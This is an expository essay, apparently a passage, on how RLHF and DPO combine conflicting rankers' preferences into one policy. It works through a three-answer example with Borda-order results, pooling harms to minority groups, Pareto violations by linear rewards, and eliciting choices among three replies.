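# Aligning One Policy to People Whose Preferences Conflict

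## One policy, several rankers, and a worked case

A language model answers a prompt by drawing one reply from many possible replies, some far more likely than others. In this sense the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Developers first train it on existing text and then adjust the probabilities using human judgments. They show people two or more replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and shift the policy toward the replies people chose. A *ranker* is a person who orders outputs from better to worse, or a group of people who order them alike. The usual term in research papers is "annotator" or "labeler".

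Developers collect these orderings from many rankers but train only one policy. When two rankers put the same replies in opposite order, whoever combines the orderings into a single training target settles the disagreement, perhaps without noticing. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting individual preferences into collective decisions.

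### From comparisons to a policy

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers train on comparisons because picking the better of two replies is much easier than writing an ideal one. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a *reference policy*, a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example replies. Developers sample replies from it and record which ones rankers prefer. A longer ranking breaks up into pairs, so someone who ranks A above C and C above B has supplied three comparisons.

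To learn anything from the comparisons, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two replies, and the left-hand side is the probability that the ranker chooses *y*₁ over *y*₂. The *utility* *u*(*x*, *y*) is how good a reply truly is for that ranker. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The number β is the ranker's *choice sharpness*. When β = 0, she chooses at random, and when β is large, she picks the better reply almost every time. With β = 1 and a utility difference of 1, she picks the better reply 73% of the time.

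Because nobody observes *u*, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the reply that won the comparison and *y*<sub>l</sub> the one that lost. As Liu and colleagues stress, only differences in reward matter, so adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous, because a consistent chooser with mild preferences and an erratic chooser with strong ones can produce the same recorded choices.

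The reward then drives the last step, in which developers look for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer 𝔼 is an average over prompts, and the inner 𝔼 is an average over replies drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). It is zero when π matches the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub> and grows as π moves away from it. The coefficient λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, and the whole term is called the *KL penalty*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the replies in its training data, and an unpenalized policy tends to collapse onto a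 few high-scoring replies.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Each reply's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales these products to sum to one. When λ is small, a slight gap in reward becomes a large gap in probability. Halpern and colleagues point out that mistakes in combining people's judgments grow in the same way.

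Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives *r* = λ log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + λ log *Z*(*x*), and since *Z* depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one reply from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an expression with no reward model in it:

$$\min_{\pi}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

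The average is now over recorded comparisons. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), replaces reinforcement learning with an ordinary classification loss. (The original paper writes β for λ.) If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy. Neither formula has a symbol for who made each comparison.

### Noise, mixed aims and conflict

Leaving that person out does no harm if everyone wants the same thing and some people make mistakes. It matters a great deal if people want different things, and the labels may not show which is true. Suppose 80% of labels put answer A above answer C, 80% put C above B, and 80% put A above B. We would see these percentages if everybody ordered the answers A, C, B and got each comparison wrong one time in five. We would also see them if four-fifths of the labels came from people who firmly held that order and one-fifth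 from people who firmly held the reverse.

Those counts don't fit a single Bradley–Terry model, under which 80% for A over C and 80% for C over B would imply 94% for A over B. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. But the misfit occurs in both stories, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

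Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in anonymous labels could come from one noisy population, two camps with firm and opposite preferences, or people with no preference who are forced to choose. Asking the same person twice distinguishes noise from camps. In the 80% example, two different people disagree 32% of the time under either explanation. One person asked twice also contradicts herself 32% of the time if everyone answers noisily, but never does if there are two firm camps. This calculation assumes that her second answer is independent of her first, so a ranker who remembers and repeats her answer would appear to have a firm preference.

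Collecting more labels is an easy way to reduce noise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the most common label from three of them raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%. Much of that disagreement seems to come from difficulty or inattention. When people want different things, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the majority's size.

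Labels can also conflict because one person has several aims. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the early RLHF model InstructGPT, reports that labelers were asked to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeler could therefore rank the same two replies to a dangerous request differently at each stage. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) groups this with noise and differences between people as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. That grouping is useful for the mathematics of fitting a reward, but it obscures who gains and who loses. A person with several aims can say which matters more to her, and she is the one who loses whatever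 she gives up. When different people's preferences conflict, one person gains and another loses, and only then does the question arise of whose preferences a single policy should serve.

Conflicting preferences do not seem to be rare. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The paper traced most of the divergence to factors such as length, format and ambiguous prompts, and only a minority to errors in the replies. That attribution rests on the researchers' own reading of sampled pairs, so it is weaker evidence of lasting groups with different preferences than repeated questions would be. Nobody can check many other datasets for divergence because major public collections keep only one label for each comparison, as *From Noise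 to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out.

### The three-answer case

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the customers who rate its replies come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The remaining customers may be unable to afford college without the grant. A simplified version of this case has one prompt and three answers: A covers essays and deadlines, B covers the grant, and C has some of both. Ranker 1 represents the wealthier customers and ranker 2 represents the others.

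| | Ranker 1's utility | Ranker 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 |
| Answer C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 |
| Reference policy (each answer one-third of the time) | 0.533 | 0.533 |

Ranker 1's type supplies 80% of the comparisons, but that share doesn't determine how much either ranker should count. The common scale from 0 to 1 is also a stipulation. It assumes that the best answer is worth as much to one ranker as to the other, which comparisons alone could not establish.

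On a graph with ranker 1's utility on the horizontal axis and ranker 2's on the vertical, A is at (1, 0), C at (0.6, 0.6) and B at (0, 1). A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time yields an average of 0.8 for ranker 1 and 0.3 for ranker 2, which is midway between the two points. Other proportions of A and C give the rest of the line between them, and mixtures of all three answers fill the triangle. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses this property in general form. If a machine can pick among policies at random, each party's expected utility is the weighted average of what the separate policies would give, so the attainable set is convex. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds something similar for threshold decisions, where randomizing can enlarge the set of available trade-offs but never shrink it, though whether it helps in practice depends on the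 data. A coin toss between A and B gives each ranker an expected utility of 0.5, but any single toss gives one ranker 1 and the other 0.

Some policies in the triangle are worse for every ranker than another available policy. The reference policy gives each ranker 0.533, while always answering C would give each 0.6. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the policies from which no ranker can gain without another losing; *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) states this condition for any number of parties. Here the frontier is the line from A to C followed by the line from C to B. The straight line from A to B lies inside it. Any policy that sometimes gives A and sometimes gives B can be improved by moving one percentage point of probability from each to C, because each ranker then loses 0.01 and gains 0.012.

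Moving along the frontier helps one ranker at the other's expense. Going from A to C, ranker 1 loses 0.4 and ranker 2 gains 0.6; going on from C to B, ranker 1 loses another 0.6 and ranker 2 gains only 0.4. Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. We can't read the weights off the picture, and choosing them requires a rule for weighing one ranker's gain against another's loss.

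Suppose developers used only ranker 1's utilities as the reward, with a KL penalty of weight λ = 0.5. The exact solution gives A 63% of the time, C 28% and B 9%. Ranker 1's expected utility rises from 0.533 to 0.80, and ranker 2's drops to 0.26. With λ = 0.1, the policy answers A 98% of the time and ranker 2's expected utility is about 0.01. The exponential formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so a policy trained this way always stops slightly inside the frontier. At λ = 0.5, a mixture of only A and C could have given ranker 1 the same 0.80 and ranker 2 0.30.

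### When one policy is a choice

Some systems need a single policy because each decision affects everyone. Critch gives the examples of a couple who share a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands, and of two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together. The parties could instead each get their own system, and Critch worries that they will, leading to conflict between the robots in the first case and an arms race in the second. A shared policy has to offer each party more than it would get from a system of its own.

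A chatbot is different, since it talks to people one at a time. In the three-answer case, it could give answer A to ranker 1 and answer B to ranker 2, for utilities of (1, 1), which no single policy can reach. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for what she calls bounded personalization, in which answers vary by user within safety limits that are the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy is still called for when the system can't tell which type of user it is talking to, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

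The (1, 1) also holds only if each ranker cares only about the answer she gets herself. That is a reasonable assumption for advice about college applications. It fails when the prompt asks for help making a weapon, or for a flattering lie about an election, because what the chatbot tells ranker 1 can hurt ranker 2, so the two again share one decision.

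## What happens when conflicting rankings are pooled

*Pooled training* fits one reward, or one policy, to everyone's comparisons without using who made them. Standard RLHF and DPO both work this way. When people rank replies differently, the fitting step still gives each reply a single score. The optimization step can then make a reply with a modestly higher score far more likely than the others.

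### How the fitted reward orders the answers

Suppose ranker *i* supplies a share η<sub>i</sub> of the comparisons and picks *y*₁ over *y*₂ with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>. In the anonymous data, *y*₁ then wins with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_i \eta_i\, p_i(y_1 \succ y_2).$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) shows that the reward model's loss depends on the rankers only through this weighted mixture. Two populations with the same mixture therefore produce the same reward, even if their members would feel differently about the result.

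In the three-answer case, assume that each ranker always picks the answer she prefers. Ranker 1 orders the answers A, C, B and ranker 2 orders them B, C, A, so they disagree about every pair. Ranker 1's 80% share of the labels becomes an 80% win rate for A over C, for A over B and for C over B. No single Bradley–Terry reward reproduces those three rates. To find the closest one, set the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's reward to zero. If every pair comes up equally often, this gives one condition for each answer *a*:

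$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b).$$

The left-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted reward predicts for *a* when it meets every other answer once. The right-hand side is the number it actually gets on average. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of opponents gives the *Borda score*, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. If *a* has a higher reward than *b*, it has better predicted odds against every third answer and is also the favorite against *b*. It therefore has more predicted wins and, by the condition above, more actual wins. Ranking the answers by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

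Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned reward follows the Borda order under any hidden context, including differences between rankers. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for any answer. They also add a small penalty on large rewards, since an answer that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite reward. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO, where the ratio π/π<sub>ref</sub> replaces the reward and also follows the Borda order.

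The Borda scores in the three-answer case are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.2 for B. By symmetry, the fitted rewards are *t*, 0 and −*t*, where σ(*t*) + σ(2*t*) = 1.6, so *t* is about 0.97. These rewards predict that A beats C 73% of the time and B 87% of the time, although both true rates are 80%.

### What the Borda score leaves out

With noise-free labels, the score doesn't reflect how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another. If ranker 1 supplies a share *p* of the labels, A scores *p*, C scores 0.5 and B scores 1 − *p*. C therefore never wins outright, and ties for first only when *p* is 0.5. This would be true even if C were worth 0.95 to both rankers, because neither ranker's labels would change.

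Noise in the rankers' choices helps the pooled ranking match average utility. Suppose both rankers follow the Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness β = 1, so that they often pick the worse answer when the two are close in utility. C then has the highest Borda score when ranker 1's share is between about 40% and 60%, which is almost exactly the range in which C has the highest average utility. The sigmoid function is nearly a straight line for small utility differences, so averaging people's choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their utilities. Shirali and colleagues identify this approximation as the condition under which DPO would maximize average reward. The approximation gets worse as people's preferences become firmer. The worst-case shortfall in average utility is called distortion.

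The score also depends on which comparisons developers collect. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three replies. The first type values the replies at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. The second reply has the highest average value. But if the third reply's share of the replies sampled for comparison rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from favoring the second reply to favoring the first. More data wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

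They found something similar in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. From the answers, they estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third of the four options had the highest Borda score, though no group ranked it first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each option came up for comparison changed the Borda winner. In the three-answer case, the mix of comparisons doesn't affect the order, because A wins 80% of the time against either opponent. The survey estimates depend on an assumed model of how people choose, but the groups and their disagreement are real.

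A rule that counts wins also gives rankers a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If ranker 1 supplies 55% of the labels and everyone is truthful, A comes first with a score of 0.55. If ranker 2 instead pretends to prefer C to B, C still wins 45% of its comparisons with A but now wins all of its comparisons with B, so its score rises from 0.5 to 0.725. A policy that nearly always gives the top-scoring answer would switch from A to C, and ranker 2's utility would rise from about 0 to about 0.6. This lie can put C first only if ranker 1 supplies less than two-thirds of the labels, so it would fail at 80%.

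### From a majority to near-certainty

So far the majority's answer merely has the highest reward. How much more often the policy gives that answer depends on the KL penalty. With only two answers, A and B, and a share *p* of the labels for A, the fitted reward gap is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Putting it into the exact solution for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

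Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and 80% of the labels favor A. With λ = 1, the policy's odds of choosing A are 4 to 1, the same as in the labels, so it chooses like a randomly drawn labeler. With λ = 0.25, the odds are 4⁴ to 1, and A gets 99.6% of the probability. With λ = 0.1, the odds are about a million to one. Narrow majorities are amplified too. If 55% of the labels favor A and λ = 0.05, the policy answers A 98% of the time.

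With all three answers and a reference policy that gives each one-third of the time, the numbers are as follows.

| | Borda score | Fitted reward | Policy at λ = 1 | Policy at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.97 | 66% | 98% |
| Answer C | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 2% |
| Answer B | 0.2 | −0.97 | 9% | 0.04% |
| Ranker 1's expected utility | | | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Ranker 2's expected utility | | | 0.24 | 0.01 |

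Both rankers started from 0.533 under the reference policy. At λ = 1, ranker 1 has gained 0.27 and ranker 2 has lost 0.29. At λ = 0.25, ranker 1 has gained 0.46 and ranker 2 has lost 0.52. If the two count equally, training has made them worse off on average at both values of λ. If they count in proportion to how many labels each gave, training has made them better off on average, and the utilitarian rule with weights of 80% and 20% would also choose A. The pooled result is consistent with those weights, but nobody chose them. They depend on who happened to do the labeling, and a company that recruited its labelers elsewhere would have had different weights.

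A strong KL penalty can give ranker 2 some protection because it leaves B some probability, but only by holding the policy close to the reference policy. If the reference policy had almost never given answer B, a strong penalty would have kept it rare.

### A lower bound on a group's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to prove a general result about this loss for RLHF. They call it an impossibility result. Their reward is linear, *r*(*x*, *y*) = ⟨φ, ψ(*x*, *y*)⟩, where ψ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and reply, φ is a list of weights to learn, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The features have length at most *D*. Let φ\* be the weights fitted to the pooled labels and φ<sub>u</sub> the weights that describe group *u* alone. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the bound

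$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here η<sub>u</sub> is the group's share of the labels, and ε measures how much the group's choices differ from everyone else's. With only two groups, ε is the total variation distance between them, which for a single comparison is the difference between their choice probabilities. In the three-answer case, ranker 1 always picks A over C and ranker 2 never does, so ε = 1. The pooled rate of 80% is 0.2 away from ranker 1's rate and 0.8 away from ranker 2's, and each distance equals ε(1 − η<sub>u</sub>) for that ranker. The rest of the bound's proof converts a distance between choice probabilities into a distance between weights.

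The main theorem concerns the policy. Write *F*<sub>u</sub>(π) for group *u*'s expected reward under π minus the KL penalty, and let π<sub>u</sub> be the best policy for that group alone. The *alignment gap* is how much the group loses by getting the pooled policy instead. The printed theorem is

$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{pooled}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{64\,\lambda^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2},$$

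where μ measures how much the features vary (it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from them) and *L* is the reciprocal of the smallest probability that the policy gives any reply. The original writes β for λ and λ<sub>ψ</sub> for μ. The guaranteed gap is larger for a group with more distinctive preferences or fewer labels.

The printed formula seems to contain an error. The preceding line of the proof has the squared distance between the weights, so substituting the earlier bound gives ε²(1 − η<sub>u</sub>)², not ε(1 − η<sub>u</sub>). The squared version is a weaker guarantee because both factors are at most one. For a group with 10% of the labels and ε = 0.5, the formula's last factor drops from 0.45 to 0.20. The proof also sets the curvature of the objective to 1, although the curvature comes from the KL penalty and shrinks with λ. Finally, it assumes the fitted reward matches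 the mixture exactly, which a single Bradley–Terry reward generally can't do.

None of this changes the direction of the result, but the formula doesn't help much in estimating a loss. A language model can produce an enormous number of replies, most of them with almost no probability, so *L* is huge and the guaranteed gap is tiny. "Impossibility" is also a strong word for the result, because the theorem compares the pooled policy with one made for the group alone, and no single policy can match that for two groups who want opposite things. For example, always answering C leaves each ranker 0.4 short of her favorite answer. The theorem does establish that a group's loss from pooling grows with its distinctiveness and shrinks as its share of the labels rises.

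### Tests with simulated rankers

The experiments in the same paper give a better idea of the size of the effect. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users. One group wanted replies an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted replies only a PhD student in the field could understand. They varied how many users came from each group, trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons, and measured how accurately it predicted each group's choices.

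| Ratio of users in training | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the damage occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, where the minority's accuracy falls by 22 points and the majority's rises by only 6. From 2:1 on, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would. The last column weights the groups equally. A developer who tested the 10:1 model on data with the same mix would measure about 69% accuracy, practically the same as with balanced groups, and would see no sign of a problem.

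A balanced reward model averaged 68.6% accuracy across the two groups, which is a little surprising. If the groups had disagreed about every pair, the model would have been wrong for one group whenever it was right for the other, and the average could not have exceeded 50%. Assuming that both groups judged the same test pairs, they must have agreed about at least 37% of them. They were less opposed than the two rankers in the three-answer case, but the minority still lost heavily.

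Chakraborty and colleagues also trained policies, using the small language model GPT-2 and a collection of movie reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the comparisons favored the text with the more positive sentiment and 20% favored the shorter text. The policy trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored length. I find this more informative than the reward-model accuracies alone because the two aims hardly conflict. A review can be both positive and short, and their maximin method found a policy that served both groups.

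In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller simulation with 60 programmed raters. Twenty preferred concise replies, twenty detailed ones, and twenty technical, formal ones. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. A simple reward model fitted to all the comparisons predicted one group's choices 56.2% of the time and the other two groups' choices 41.2% and 40.3%. When the researchers sorted the raters into clusters and fitted a separate reward model to each, the figures rose to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%.

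The paper attributes the pooled result to a majority outweighing minorities, but all three groups had twenty raters, so group size can't explain it. It also describes the setting as noise-free, although the raters followed their own group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time. The researchers held out a quarter of the raters for testing, which left roughly 80 comparisons per group and a margin of error of about 11 points on each percentage. They did not train a policy. The simulation is decent evidence that one reward fits three conflicting groups badly, but it is weak evidence about which group the reward will fit worst.

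With simulated raters, researchers can tell a group's loss apart from noise more easily than with people, because they programmed what each rater wants. But they also decide how much the groups conflict, and GPT-4 instructed to favor replies that only a PhD student could follow is probably more extreme than most human labelers. These experiments show that pooling hurts a minority when a sharp conflict exists, but they can't show how often such conflicts occur or how large the loss is among real users.

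### Overruling a unanimous preference

A fitted reward can also score *b* above *a* even when every ranker prefers *a* to *b*. This can't happen under the assumptions behind the Borda result. Anyone who prefers *b* to some third answer also prefers *a* to it, so *a* wins at least as often as *b* against every other answer, and *a* always beats *b*. But the result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently to any value. A real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one reply changes the scores of others.

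Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied the simplest such model, a linear reward, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They proved that it can violate *Pareto optimality*, the condition that if every ranker prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher reward. This can happen even when every ranker's own preferences are linear in the same features, and the failure occurs with a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

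The three-answer case shows how. Suppose a reply has two features, its utility *u*₁ for ranker 1 and its utility *u*₂ for ranker 2. It's hard to imagine more helpful features. The fitted rewards of 0.97, 0 and −0.97 then correspond to exactly one linear formula:

$$r = 0.97\,u_1 - 0.97\,u_2.$$

Ranker 2's utility has a negative weight in the fitted reward because, on these three answers, the more ranker 2 likes an answer, the less ranker 1 does. A fourth answer, C′, is a better-written version of C. C is worth 0.6 to each ranker, while C′ is worth 0.65 to ranker 1 and 0.75 to ranker 2. Both rankers prefer C′, but its reward is −0.10, lower than C's reward of 0.

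Adding C′ to the training data, with every pair compared equally often, would correct the order, but not if C′ were better than C by only 0.005 for ranker 1 and 0.015 for ranker 2. The two replies would then be nearly identical, and comparing them would have almost no effect on the fit next to the large effect of the disputed comparisons between very different replies. Ge and colleagues' counterexample also relies on near-copies. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how large the weights can get. Large reward differences on disputed pairs raise the loss because some ranker always disagrees with them, and this keeps the weights from growing. Common comparisons, and comparisons between replies with very different features, have the most influence on how the fit sets the weights within that limit.

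Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward does not necessarily solve the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers on which the best fit overrules a unanimous preference. They do the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, under suitable limits on the parameters. The constructions use enough answers to determine the reward completely, so it cannot be adjusted to rank two nearly identical answers correctly. This proves that such a dataset exists for each of these models, but not that ordinary datasets cause the same failure. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

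One proposed repair, from Ge and colleagues, replaces the loss with a voting rule. An answer's Copeland score depends on how many other answers it beats by majority vote. The rule fills a ranking from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward could place there without contradicting the earlier choices or any unanimous preference. The resulting ranking respects every unanimous preference, and it respects every majority preference whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of linear feasibility problems to solve grows with the square of the number of answers.

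Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that this voting rule may return nothing if the rankers' own orders aren't linear in the features. They also found a wrong parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which they say is correctable. Their alternative adds a separate correction to each reply's linear reward and looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method drops enough of them to break it. The corrections exist only for replies in the dataset, so a developer can't use them on new ones. A further version therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and discards the corrections at the end.

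They tested it on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 such exercises, the ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. Their method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively. The data come from people, so the ordinary reward can overrule unanimous preferences in practice as well as in theory, though it did so at about a tenth of the rate at which it overruled other majorities. The percentages cover the same comparisons used for fitting, so they are little evidence of how the method would do on new statements.

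Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. If the feature differences between the two replies in each comparison all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, the best-fitting linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about replies outside the dataset. Because the data is symmetric, turning the reward's weights toward a ranker's own weights, without changing their length, always lowers that ranker's part of the loss. If the reward got a unanimous preference wrong, one could turn its weights toward all the rankers' at once and lower the total loss, so it couldn't have been the best fit. With the two utilities as features, this rules out a negative weight on *u*₂. Rescaling easily makes the lengths equal, but covering all directions equally may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and it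 isn't enough without equal lengths.

A majority's preference can still lose under this scheme, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. A rule that always follows the majority must switch completely from one side to the other when a group's share passes 50%, and a gradual shift might be better in many applications. Their doubt matters for ranker 2. In the original three-answer case, the rankers disagree about every pair, so there is no unanimous preference to protect. Following the majority on each pair gives the order A, C, B, the same as pooled training.

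## Finding out who disagrees and why

Before developers can decide whose preferences should give way, they need to know which orderings people hold and how many people hold each one. Anonymous pairwise labels often can't tell them. The 80% win rates in the three-answer case, for A over C, C over B and A over B, fit two firm camps, but they also fit three quite different ones:

| | Two camps | Three camps |
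|---|---|---|
| Order A, C, B | 80% | 60% |
| Order B, C, A | 20% | none |
| Order C, A, B | none | 20% |
| Order B, A, C | none | 20% |
| Share who would pick A, C or B from all three | 80%, 0%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |

Pooled training would produce the same policy for both populations, one that mostly answers A. In the population with two camps, a fifth of the people would get their least favorite answer. In the population with three camps, nobody would, because everyone ranks A first or second. Asking people to pick the best of all three answers tells the populations apart, since C gets no votes in one and 20% in the other.

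### Why a third answer helps

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, studied this problem in a more general form. They assume that a person's reward for a reply is θ · ψ(*x*, *y*), where ψ is a list of the reply's features and θ is a list of weights that differs from person to person. (The original writes β for θ.) The aim is to recover how θ is distributed across the population. Now suppose half the people have weights θ and half have exactly the opposite weights, −θ. If *d* is the reward difference between two replies for someone in the θ half, the share of labels favoring the better one is

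$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Every pair splits evenly, whatever θ is, so we can't tell from anonymous labels, however many we collect, whether the two halves disagree strongly or barely at all.

A choice among three replies doesn't have this problem. Suppose half the people give the replies rewards of *t*, 0 and −*t*, the other half give them −*t*, 0 and *t*, and everyone picks a reply with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The middle reply is then picked with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>t</sup> + *e*<sup>−t</sup>), which is 33% when *t* = 0, 24% when *t* = 1 and 12% when *t* = 2. The less often people pick it, the more strongly the two halves disagree. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics. It says that with unlimited people, one choice each from three or more replies is enough to identify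 the whole distribution of θ, provided that the features of the replies vary in every direction, the replies people see are unrelated to their preferences, and the distribution doesn't have very heavy tails.

The phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle overstates what the paper proves, because its negative result covers only one binary comparison per person. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied pairs from the same person would identify her θ, although the number needed grows with the number of features. In the table above, asking each person to compare both A with C and B with C would distinguish two camps from three. Everyone who picks C over A would pick B over C if there are two camps, but C over B if there are three.

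They also ran a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, in which each simulated user made a single choice. When users chose between two replies, policies trained on inferred clusters predicted the two opposed types' preferences 52% and 55% of the time. When users chose among three, both figures rose to 58%. Policies trained on much more data with the true types known reached 76% and 77%, so most of the gap remained. Some of the improvement may have come from more data, because a pick from three replies records two wins instead of one.

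Choices among three answers aren't always enough either. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any number *k*, two populations can match on every choice among up to *k* answers and still differ on some choice among *k* + 1. The theorem about θ avoids this only because it assumes a particular model of how people choose. With the right assumption, pairwise data can be enough too. If developers knew that C was a compromise nobody ranks last, they could rule out the order B, A, C, and the three 80% rates would imply two camps. But they would need to know this in advance, and usually they don't.

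Questions that ask people to compare more answers take more effort. Ouaguenouni and colleagues count a pick from three answers as two pairwise comparisons, since a person can compare two answers and then compare the winner with the third. By their formula, it takes about 230,000 people making one such pick each to estimate every three-way vote share among ten answers to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. If each person ranks all ten answers instead, about 1,900 people are enough, but each needs around 22 comparisons. These are worst-case numbers for a single prompt. They also assume that nobody makes mistakes, which seems optimistic when each person makes that many comparisons.

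### What people get to compare

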